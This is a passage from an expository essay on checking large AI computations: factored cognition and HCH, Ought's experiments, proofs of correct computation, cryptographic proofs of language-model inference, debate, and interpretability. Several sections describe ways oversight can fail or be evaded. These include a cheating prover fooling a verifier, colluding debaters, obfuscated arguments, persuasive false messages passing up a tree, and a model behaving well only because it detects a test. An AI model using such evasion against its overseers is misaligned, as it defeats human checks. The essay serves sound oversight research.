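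Newman's argument is also about the program, whereas Humphreys's is about the run. Ten lines of code can produce 10^15 steps, and writing the code well doesn't enable anyone to follow them. Newman denies that anyone has to. The two therefore disagree mainly about which parts of a computation are relevant.

Newman's remedy is much harder to apply to trained networks. Engineers can write the program that runs a language model in tidy components, but the model's answers depend mostly on its parameters, which come from training. Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers usually choose only the type of network, the learning procedure and the training data. A network's opacity may therefore not come from kludges, and the network may never have had a modular design to restore. Newman's standard still makes sense, because a network would be easier to check if its parts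 had separate jobs and limited connections. But careful programming alone can't ensure this structure, which would have to come from training.

Zednik himself doubts that most people need to know about parameters. He keeps Humphreys's definition of opacity but argues that the relevant elements differ from person to person. In one of his examples, a system estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. The teller needs to know what kind of information to enter and which output to pass on. The engineer who improves the system needs to know about its parameters, or about patterns inside it that represent something more general. A regulator needs to know whether the system complies with privacy and discrimination laws.

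Beisbart objects to making relevance depend on each person's aims, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked. Zednik's approach largely avoids this problem because it uses people's roles to determine what they need to know. For example, a regulator who doesn't care about discrimination still lacks knowledge that her job requires.

None of these people needs a list of every multiplication, so the number of steps alone doesn't make the system opaque to them. The regulator's task is still difficult because she wants to know how the system treats every possible applicant, and even a complete check of one applicant's computation would not tell her that.

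## The view that the work can be divided into pieces people can check

About 28 million people could redo the arithmetic behind a 500-token answer, but each would see only a long list of multiplications. People who think the work can be divided want a better *decomposition*, meaning a way of splitting a task into parts that people can check separately. Newman's well-built software has a decomposition because its programmers designed it that way, but for a hard question somebody has to find one.

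The best-known version of this view is *factored cognition*, the proposal to split hard thinking into many small tasks, each done by someone who sees only that task. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set it out in a series of talks in 2018. He wanted to divide the reasoning that supports an answer, rather than the arithmetic inside a neural network. This reasoning is a separate computation from the network's, made of steps people can read. Checking those steps can show that a model's answer is right, but not how the model arrived at it.

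### One question and 821 tasks

Suppose a resident asks whether her town spent more on roads than on schools over the past ten years. The town has published ten 400-page volumes of accounts, and nobody may work on the question for more than 15 minutes.

1. Anna sees the question and a list of the volumes. She writes 20 smaller questions, such as "How much did the town spend on roads in 2019?", and attaches a reference to the right volume to each.
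2. Ben sees that one question and the 2019 volume. He doesn't know that anyone is comparing roads with schools. He divides the volume into 40 parts of ten pages and asks for the total of the road entries in each part.
3. Carla sees ten pages and Ben's request. She adds up the road entries and returns "£212,000".
4. Ben adds the 40 figures he receives and returns "£8.1 million".
5. Anna adds up ten totals for roads and ten for schools. She returns "Yes, £84 million against £79 million".

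This makes 1 + 20 + 800 = 821 tasks and about 205 hours of work, but if everyone is available at once, Anna has her answer in 45 minutes.

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which copies of one person do all the tasks. He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. Hugh must ask it only questions that are easier than his own, because if he always passed his question on unchanged, nobody would ever do any work. Ought's version also gives each task a budget, which the person divides among the smaller questions.

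The number of tasks grows quickly. If everyone asks 100 helpers, three levels of delegation produce

1 + 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,101 tasks

If each person spends 15 minutes on a task and divides it among 100 helpers, three levels of helpers reach a million tasks. The work would take about 126 working years in total, or two and a half careers, and a fourth level would bring it to about 250 careers. Each person would also have only nine seconds per helper to write the question and read the answer. With ten helpers each, they would have 90 seconds per helper, but reaching a million tasks would take six levels.

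Christiano proposed training models to do the work instead of hiring a million people. The first model learns to imitate a person with a few helpers, copies of that model become the next person's helpers, and the process repeats. If everyone has two helpers, 99 rounds would imitate a tree of about 10^30 tasks. However, a model trained this way learns to give the tree's answers without writing out the steps, so people would have to run at least part of the tree in full to check the steps.

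HCH differs from one person with unlimited time because nobody in the tree thinks for long. The idealised checker could spend a year learning a subject and use it for the rest of her work, but in HCH, what one person learns helps another only if she can write it down and the other can absorb it in 15 minutes. Stuhlmüller himself thought a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook would be especially hard to divide, because readers normally get that far by solving many easier problems and forming concepts along the way. One defender of HCH guessed that ten levels of people, each with a day to work and ten questions to ask, might get from no calculus to general relativity. That would take about 89,000 careers of work, and none of them would have time to become fluent in calculus.

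### Why hard questions might divide

The view depends on the hypothesis that hard questions can be split into parts that people can answer without knowing the wider context. Ordinary teamwork is only weak evidence for this hypothesis, because team members usually know what the project is for.

Stuhlmüller argued more generally that people can carry out any algorithm by passing small questions around, so the arrangement can in principle compute anything a computer can. If it fails on some problem, this must be because people working for 15 minutes at a time couldn't find the right algorithm. He thought they might find it by asking for help with that too. For example, Anna's first question could be "How should we approach this?", and she could spend most of her budget on the answer.

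This seems a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the method works on hard questions. Like the argument that only time is lacking, it shows that a suitable tree exists but not that anyone would find it. Stuhlmüller and Christiano also had a practical motive, which was to get answers that would be easier to trust than those of a system trained only on results. A bad answer would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed one by one.

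Checking a solution requires less than finding one, because once an expert or an AI system has found the reasoning and divided it up, people only have to judge the parts. This assumes only that a good division exists, not that people could find it themselves. Debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges one branch of the tree of arguments, also relies on this weaker assumption.

### Experiments with people

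Between September and November 2018, researchers working with Ought asked 103 volunteer programmers to solve puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. A programmer from this group working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In the relay, each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the problem. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

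This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and 15 of the puzzles had no more than five players. The organisers did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for beginners.

The results on individual puzzles are more informative. In one puzzle, a single wrong line of code remained after 41 players, probably because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same participant made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

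Ought (2020) later tested the hypothesis more directly by asking people to judge one step of an argument without seeing the others. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with supporting subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Judges then estimated how likely a single step was to be right, and the researchers counted a claim as true only if every step passed. They analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 claims, of which 24 were true.

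Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges assessed two-level arguments step by step, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true ones. It was right about 69 per cent of the claims, compared with about 51 per cent if it had rejected them all. But Ought chose the passing mark after seeing the judgments, and with one of the other marks it reports, the procedure was right about only 59 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment shows that people can catch some bad arguments this way, but they can't do so reliably even when an argument has only about four steps.

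*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split questions into parts, answered each part and rated its own confidence. People then answered the parts on which it was unsure, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. On the questions where the model had been least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very difficult exam questions and 10 on factual questions that require searching. It made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model had split up the topic of a conversation, which does not help anyone judge whether a speaker is lying.

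The contrast fits the hypothesis that some questions divide well and others don't. But the samples were small, with about 15 exam questions and about ten questions from each deception test. The model also recombined the parts itself, so people checked some of the parts but not how it combined them.

### Experiments with models

Early experiments with models showed how quickly errors build up. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. Some problems were nested expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), which the model answered either in one step or one operation at a time. Others used functions defined in terms of earlier functions. Finding g(5), for example, required two values of f, each supplied by a separate run of the model, so the number of runs roughly doubled with each level of functions.

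| Levels | Expressions, step by step | Expressions, at once | Functions, divided | Functions, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Dividing the work helped at every level, but accuracy still fell sharply as the number of levels rose. If the model had had the same 66 per cent chance of getting each level of an expression right, it would have solved 44 per cent of the problems at two levels and 29 per cent at three. It did worse because the steps also became harder as the expressions grew. At three levels, nearly half of its answers had the wrong number of steps or were too badly formed for a program to read.

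OpenAI researchers tried the method on a much less tidy task, summarising novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so they didn't have to read the book. The researchers estimated that collecting ratings on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

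For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the model's summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any of the smaller tasks, because the final summary contained the errors from every level below. But a reader who doubted an isolated fact could trace it down through the tree to the original passage.

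Both experiments used models that are now years out of date. Later work suggests that people can control the build-up of errors if the steps are simple enough. In the puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, report a run in which language models made every move correctly. A fresh call to a model chose each move, seeing only what it needed for that move. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of all the others. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

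P = (1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the first mistake should come after about 100 moves. With k = 4, P is about 10^−8, and the chance of any mistake in the whole solution is about 1 per cent. This assumes that the votes are independent, as with the checker who rechecks her own steps. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce shared mistakes by discarding badly formatted answers, which often come with bad reasoning. They divided the task into steps themselves, and they say that finding good divisions automatically is still an open problem.

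Developers can also supervise steps during training. A *process reward model* scores each intermediate step of another model's reasoning, whereas older methods scored only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has a right answer that someone can check by itself. Open-ended work often has no such answers to train on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says developers could divide such work and pass people's judgments of the parts up to the main task, but it still describes this as a possibility.

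### Four objections

Critics say context is lost each time the work changes hands. Suppose a note on page 3 of the 2019 accounts explains that Mill Lane is the driveway of a school. Carla, who has pages 210 to 219, finds £60,000 for resurfacing Mill Lane and counts it as roads. Nobody could find the error by checking her pages alone. Wu and colleagues saw the same problem when a model summarised *Pride and Prejudice*. The model was given only a passage in which somebody asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance, and it summarised this as a proposal of marriage. In Ought's experiment, judges read that a film was about "rich kids" and "slumming brats" and accepted that the characters were at high school. The full review made clear they were immature adults.

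Helpers could be allowed to look at more of the material, or to ask what a question is for. Wu and colleagues gave their model summaries of the preceding passages. Looking or asking helps when a helper suspects that something is missing, but Carla has no reason to suspect that. It would be better for Ben to look for general notes first and attach them to all 40 requests, though he would have to expect such notes to exist. Each addition also takes some of the 15 minutes.

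Some insights come only from holding many parts in mind at once. A novelist may show resentment growing through small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. One engineer who doubts factored cognition describes projects where the best fix for a laser problem was to change an algorithm, which he could see only because he knew about both. Defenders reply that a huge tree could search for such connections by brute force. A book of 400 passages has 79,800 pairs, so people could check them all. But the resentment may show only when ten passages are read together, and there are about 2.6 × 10^19 ways to choose ten.

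The better reply is that people can check the connection without having to find it themselves. A critic who has read the whole novel can name the ten passages, and others can confirm that she has described them correctly. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a different approach for tasks that don't divide easily, in which each expert looks at the whole case and rules out answers within their own field. A cardiologist might say that an illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is.

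A third worry is that persuasive but wrong messages will spread up the tree. A helper near the bottom might ignore his task and return an alarming argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear. If one in 10,000 of the million helpers at the lowest level did this, there would be 100 such messages. Each would have to get past two people to reach the top. If people passed on half of these messages, about 25 would arrive, and even if they passed on only a tenth, about one would. The messages that arrived would tend to be the most persuasive, whether or not they were true.

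Defenders answer that everyone in HCH wants the same thing, unlike the staff of a real bureaucracy, and that most of the people in the tree could criticise and repeat the others' work. Strict limits on the length and form of answers would also help. Carla can return only a sum of money, which leaves little room for rhetoric. The reply is weaker for open-ended questions, because HCH consists of copies of one person. An argument that fools one copy will probably fool the copy who checks it, so the votes aren't independent.

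The remaining objection is that the person at the top of a tree of helpers may not be able to judge their answers on subjects she doesn't know. Similarly, a business owner who hires a lawyer may not know enough law to tell a good contract from a bad one, and may be no better at choosing a second lawyer to review it. The person at the top could ask several separate groups to answer the question and criticise one another, then ask them to explain their disagreement in simpler terms. This should work when the disagreement comes down to something she can judge, such as whether an entry appears on a page. When it comes down to which group has better judgment, adding more helpers doesn't make her better able to choose between them.

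### Putting checked parts back together

Anna's answer is certain to be right if every total from the lowest level is right, everyone above adds correctly, and the answers to each set of smaller questions settle the question they came from. People can check the totals and the additions one at a time, but the work has to be very accurate. If each of the 821 tasks goes right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them do is only 44 per cent. A few slips in the town's accounts won't change the answer, because the gap between roads and schools is £5 million, but one wrong step in a mathematical proof can make the conclusion false.

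It is harder to check in pieces whether the smaller questions settle the larger one. Anna can confirm that ten volumes, each with 40 parts of ten pages, cover all 4,000 pages, but she can't learn from the page count whether every entry means what it seems to mean. Mill Lane would still be in the wrong column even if people rechecked every sum. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, people could have answered every part correctly and still missed the lie.

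Even if all the work is correct, Anna learns only that the town spent more on roads. Nobody in the tree had to know why. She could ask whether one expensive bridge explains the difference, and others could look for it. But if the difference came from hundreds of small decisions, they would have to summarize the explanation before she could read it in 15 minutes.

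## The view that checking a few places is enough

Dividing a computation among many people doesn't reduce the total amount of checking, but checking a random sample of steps does. Auditors often check large accounts this way. If 1 per cent of a computation's steps are false, a person who checks 459 random steps has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false step, since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. At ten seconds a step, this takes about an hour and a quarter, whether the computation has a million steps or 10^15.

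### Why an ordinary sample fails

One false step can spoil a result. If one step in 10^12 is false, a million random checks have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. In a computation of exactly 10^12 steps, a person would have to check 99 per cent of the steps to have a 99 per cent chance of finding the false one.

Suppose someone multiplying 347 by 286 works out 6 × 7 and carries 5 instead of 4. The first row becomes 2,092 instead of 2,082, and the answer becomes 99,252 instead of 99,242. Anyone who wanted to cheat would make this kind of error, because every other step follows correctly from the ones before it and checking those steps would reveal nothing.

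In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a 2013 survey of ways to check work done on rented computers, Walfish and Blumberg object that sampling assumes wrong outputs are fairly common. They also doubt that running the same computation on several machines is enough, because machines with the same hardware and software can fail in the same way.

### Spreading one error over the whole record

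Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, keep the random sample but change what the checker samples from. The computer that did the work rewrites the record of its steps in an *error-correcting code*, the kind engineers use to repair damaged messages. The code adds so much redundancy that the encoded versions of two messages differ in most places, even if the originals differed by one digit.

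A record of two numbers, 3 and 5, shows how this works. We put 3 at place 0 and 5 at place 1, draw the straight line through them, and write down its height at eleven places, using arithmetic that goes back to 0 after 10. We then do the same for a false record, 3 and 6.

| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 3, 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
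| Record 3, 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The original records agree in one of two places, but the longer versions agree in only one of eleven, because two different straight lines cross at most once.

Longer records need polynomials, which are formulas such as 4 + 2t + 7t². The degree of a polynomial is its highest power, and two different polynomials of degree 100 or less agree at no more than 100 points. A record of 101 numbers, treated as values at 101 different points, determines one such polynomial. Suppose the computer writes down the polynomial's values at every point of a field of 10,007 elements, meaning the whole numbers from 0 to 10,006 with arithmetic that wraps round at 10,007. Changing one of the 101 numbers gives a different polynomial. The two polynomials agree at the 100 points where the numbers are unchanged, so they differ at the other 9,907. Checking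 one random point therefore reveals the difference with a probability of more than 99 per cent, and three independent checks all miss it about once in a million times.

The checker, however, has no true record to compare with the one she receives. She needs a test that a record passes only if its own steps are right. Walfish and Blumberg explain one using logic gates, the elementary parts of a circuit, which take in bits (0s and 1s) and put out a bit. An AND gate with inputs a and b should output c = a × b, so the quantity c − ab is 0 if the gate worked and something else if it didn't. Each type of gate has a formula like this. For a circuit with 100 gates, call these quantities e₁ to e₁₀₀ and combine them into one polynomial:

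Q(t) = e₁t + e₂t² + … + e₁₀₀t¹⁰⁰

If every gate worked, Q(t) is 0 for every t. If even one gate failed, Q(t) is 0 at no more than 100 of the 10,007 points, so an error in one gate out of a hundred shows up at more than 99 per cent of the points the checker might look at.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

Computing Q(t) at even one point still involves every gate, so computer scientists give this work to a *prover*, the powerful but untrusted party that makes the claim. A *verifier*, the weak but trusted party, questions the prover. For the questioning, Babai and colleagues use a method, now called *sumcheck*, that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had developed for large sums.

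Take f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of f are 0, 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 9. Suppose the prover claims they add up to 10.

1. The verifier asks for a formula for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The true one is 5x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To support the claim, the prover must send a formula whose values add up to 10, such as 6x + 2.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The false formula gives 32, so the prover now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 32. In fact it is 27.
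3. The verifier asks for a formula for f(5, y). The true one is 17y + 5. The prover must again send a false one, such as 22y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 32.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4. The false formula gives 93, but the verifier can work out f(5, 4) directly and gets 73.

A cheating prover goes undetected only if the verifier picks a number at which a false formula agrees with the true one. If she picks at random from 10,007 numbers, the chance of this is at most 2 in 10,007. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so a sum of 2^50 terms (about 10^15) takes 50 rounds. The prover still has to go through all the terms. Walfish and Blumberg compare the verifier to a lawyer whose questions leave a lying witness fewer and fewer possible answers.

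### What the theorem promises and what the checker must trust

Babai and colleagues were thinking of very long mathematical proofs as well as computations. They mentioned the proof of the four colour theorem, which relied on two weeks of computing, and the classification of finite simple groups, which one estimate put at 15,000 pages. They doubted that any one person had checked the whole classification.

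Their theorem covers every formal proof and every computation with a definite rule for accepting its result. For any ε greater than 0, a computer can rewrite a record of length N in about N^(1+ε) steps, and a checker can then test it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of log N. The rewritten record is called a *probabilistically checkable proof* because checking a few random places in it will expose a false proof with high probability. The method works for enormous computations because logarithms grow slowly, so that even the number of particles in the visible universe has a logarithm below 300.

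The power of the logarithm matters a great deal to a human checker, though. For N = 10^15, the base-2 logarithm is about 50. At ten seconds a step, a person could check 50 cubed, or 125,000, steps in two months, but 50 to the sixth power, about 16 billion steps, would take more than 400 careers. A smaller ε shortens the rewritten record but makes this power larger.

The checker always accepts a correct record and rejects a false one with high probability. Acceptance shows that a correct record exists and that anyone could obtain it by repairing a few digits, but not that every digit is already right. The statement to be proved must also be written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise the prover could offer a perfect proof of a slightly different statement, and a checker who reads only a few places would probably not notice.

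Babai and colleagues write that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". The checker doesn't need to trust the software or hardware that did the work, but she does have to trust the PC and the description of the program. The prover must not be able to predict her random choices, and the record must stay the same while she checks it. If the record could change, a program could make up each answer to fit her earlier questions. Babai and colleagues suggest running a second copy of the program separately, asking it some of the same questions, and rejecting the result if the answers differ.

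### From the theorem to working systems

Later researchers improved the theorem until a verifier needed to read only three random bits, and could repeat the test to become more certain. According to Walfish and Blumberg, generating and checking these proofs would have taken trillions of years and required more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe. An *interactive proof*, in which the verifier questions the prover in rounds as in the sumcheck example, avoids writing out the long record, but early versions made the prover do an impractical amount of work. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed one for people who outsource their computations, which keeps the prover's work practical for certain kinds of circuit.

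Another approach uses cryptography to make the prover fix its record in advance. The prover computes a short fingerprint of each piece of the record, then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one is left, which it sends to the verifier. To reveal a piece later, the prover sends it with the neighbouring fingerprint from each round of pairing, and the verifier recomputes the last fingerprint to confirm that the piece has not changed. For a record of 10^12 pieces, this takes only 40 neighbouring fingerprints.

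In *Computationally-Sound Proofs*, Micali used this approach to give every computation a short certificate of correctness. The guarantee is weaker than that of Babai and colleagues' checker, which is safe against any prover that has fixed its record. False certificates may exist, and although finding one would take an impractical amount of computing, a prover with unlimited computing power could do so and fool the verifier.

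In 2013 Walfish and Blumberg still described the working systems as "basically toys". The prover typically needed at least thousands of times as much computing as the original task, and researchers tested the systems on tasks such as multiplying two 150 × 150 matrices.

### Proofs that a language model ran correctly

A customer who sends a question to a hosted language model can't tell whether the company used the model it advertised or a cheaper one. A cryptographic proof can settle this. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, and each proof shows that a model with those parameters produced the answer from the customer's question.

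According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, such proofs take a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate value and use exact arithmetic, which AI chips aren't built for. The paper reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a much faster system that proves a complete reply was computed correctly, including the random choices between possible next tokens. The system takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to produce a proof for 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B. A single processor core checks the proof in 19 seconds without the model's parameters. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about six cents.

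Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that works on a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. The table adds DeepProve, with figures from Xia and colleagues, and a test from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) of zkLLM on a smaller model. The systems ran on different hardware and offer different levels of security, so the times are only roughly comparable.

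| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.7 to 0.9 s per token | 1 to 3.7 s |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 s per pass | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion (16 billion active) | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | not reported |

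FlashProve's normal setting proves less than Sable does. Each proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a text of 1,024 tokens. However, this setting keeps the parameters secret, while Sable's proofs would gradually reveal them. Xia and colleagues also list a company, Attestable, that reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but only in a blog post without peer review.

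*NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer so that many machines can work in parallel. A verifier can check a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for auditing training, the prover shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on examples an auditor chose. Generating the proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the auditor needed less than half a second to check it.

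The fastest method in this group gives up part of the guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to the ordinary record of the run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But because the record isn't encoded in a way that spreads an error across it, a single false value away from that path could presumably go unnoticed, as in an ordinary audit.

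The usefulness of a Sable proof depends on how the program is described. Language models normally use rounded decimals, and their results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests a computer handles at once. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The two versions have the same top choice for the next token at only 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard test text. Solberg also tested two related models, whose whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on exam questions and school mathematics. A Sable proof is about the whole-number version, so it gives the customer no definite information about the original unless the company serves the whole-number version.

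### Letting an opponent find the error

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a different way to find a rare error, by rewarding an AI system for finding it. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

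One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are really 172. She must also say how many there are up to 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, she has claimed 76 primes in the upper half, where there are only 75. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it again, and after ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

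Irving and colleagues show that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. They stress that this is only an analogy for debates judged by people. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4 per cent of digits when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

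### Fifty-four bits

A version called *cross-examination* needs only one exchange. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge has to read in cross-examination.

1. Alice runs the computation as a circuit and writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her record or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs.
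3. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for its output and her values for its two inputs, and checks that one gate.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one gate in her record must be wrong. Bob can find one by running the computation himself and looking for the first place where his values differ from hers. Their values agree before that gate, so the output she recorded for it can't follow from its inputs. If Alice has been honest, there is no such gate, so any accusation fails when the judge checks it.

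It takes log₂(size) bits to name a gate in a circuit, where size is the number of gates, and three more bits for the gate's values. For 2 × 10^15 gates this gives

log₂(2 × 10^15) + 3 ≈ 50.8 + 3 ≈ 54 bits

A 1,000-token answer from a trillion-parameter model would take on the order of 10^15 gates if each multiplication or addition were one gate. In practice each needs perhaps a thousand gates, but this adds only about ten bits to the number that identifies a gate. A million random checks would almost certainly miss a single bad gate, while Bob can tell the judge which gate to check.

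The judge reads so little because Alice and Bob do the rest of the work. Alice has to write out 2 × 10^15 bits, or 250 terabytes, which is more than the 200-terabyte computer proof. Bob has to search the whole record, which in practice means repeating the computation. The judge also needs to know how the circuit is connected, and Alice must not be able to change her record after Bob names a gate.

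Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited power. This assumption is milder than it sounds for a language model's arithmetic, since Bob needs only about as much computing power as Alice. It is much more demanding when finding an error takes more than repeating the work, because a debater of limited ability may miss the flaw in a long argument whose steps all look plausible (an *obfuscated argument*). Bob also has to want to win. If he colludes with Alice or isn't good enough, he will accept a false record, and the judge can't tell whether he did so or honestly found no error. Inviting several challengers would help, since only one of them needs to be able and honest.

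The judge's share can't shrink much further. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and that choosing at random what to read saves at most three bits. They conclude that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This seems too strong, because 20 is the minimum. In general, they prove only that the number grows in proportion to log n. If checking the debate takes a circuit of n² gates, for example, their formula gives 43 bits.

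### When a step needs human judgement

The sumcheck method works because each gate has an exact formula, but nobody has a formula for whether a contract clause is clear or a plan is reasonable. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the main theorems about interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs become false when a computation consults a source of answers that nobody can look inside, such as human judgement.

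Debate can still work in this situation, because a person can judge the disputed step directly. The 2023 paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements needn't grow with the length of the computation. A person checking a contract would read a small, fixed number of sentences, even if it ran to a thousand pages. The honest debater also needs only a practical amount of computing, however powerful its opponent, whereas in the 2018 version it might have had to simulate an astronomical number of steps.

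However, the reasoning must already consist of steps that people could judge correctly if they examined each one carefully. Factored cognition has nearly the same requirement. Missing context can also mislead the judge, as it misled Carla about Mill Lane. In a debate, an opponent can show the judge the missing page, but only if they notice that it matters.

### Who does the checking

A person can be the judge in cross-examination, since it takes a minute or two to look up one gate and confirm that 1 AND 0 gives 0. She has then checked one step herself, and she trusts the other 2 × 10^15 steps because she believes Bob would have found any mistake.

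With cryptographic proofs, a small trusted machine does the checking. The arithmetic behind Sable's 4,096 tokens would take one person about 7 million careers. The verifier does far less, but for a proof of that length it still computes 4.2 million fingerprints, each taking about 800 elementary operations, which would take one person about 90 careers by hand. People therefore have to rely on the verifier's program, which is at least small enough for them to read and test. Anthropic's researchers also proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each inference of a formal proof, but they only tested the programs that carry out the protocol.

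Either way, people learn that an output follows from a program and an input. A proof could show the regulator in Zednik's example that the bank ran its registered model on one application, but not how the model treats other applicants. If the model is biased, Bob has no error to point to, because every gate computed its output correctly.

Babai and colleagues call their rewritten records "transparent proofs", but the term has little to do with Creel's kinds of transparency. Rewriting a record makes it harder to read, because each number in the original belongs to a particular step, while a polynomial's value at a random point mixes all the steps together. Micali notes that ordinary proofs can also be insightful or elegant, but he sets those qualities aside and treats a proof as just a string that a checking procedure accepts.

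Verification can still be useful to people who want to understand a model. Researchers may spend months studying one set of parameters, but without verification, a customer has no cryptographic guarantee that the answer she gets came from the model they studied.

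## The view that a short explanation can replace the computation

The seven-parameter network described earlier outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. A reader can use this one-sentence description to predict the output for every input without doing any of the network's arithmetic. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and their interactions, look for similar descriptions of much larger networks.

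They expect such descriptions to exist because a model can't store a separate answer for every text it might receive, so it must reuse the same parts. A *feature* is a pattern inside the network that represents something people can name, such as Texas. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carries out one function. A description in these terms might be far shorter than the list of operations and still predict what the model does, but nobody has established how short it could be for a large model.

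The most ambitious researchers want to understand networks completely. They compare testing a model's answers to debugging a program by printing a few values instead of using a debugger, which would let the programmer stop the program and look at everything. Looking inside matters most when two explanations of a model's behavior predict the same answers. For example, a model may behave well because it is honest or because it has detected a test. These researchers also hope that knowing why a safety method works will let them tell when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

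Others have more modest aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists the ambitious approach as one of six. Another is the pragmatic approach, whose followers look for whatever helps with a particular safety task.

### From neurons to a graph

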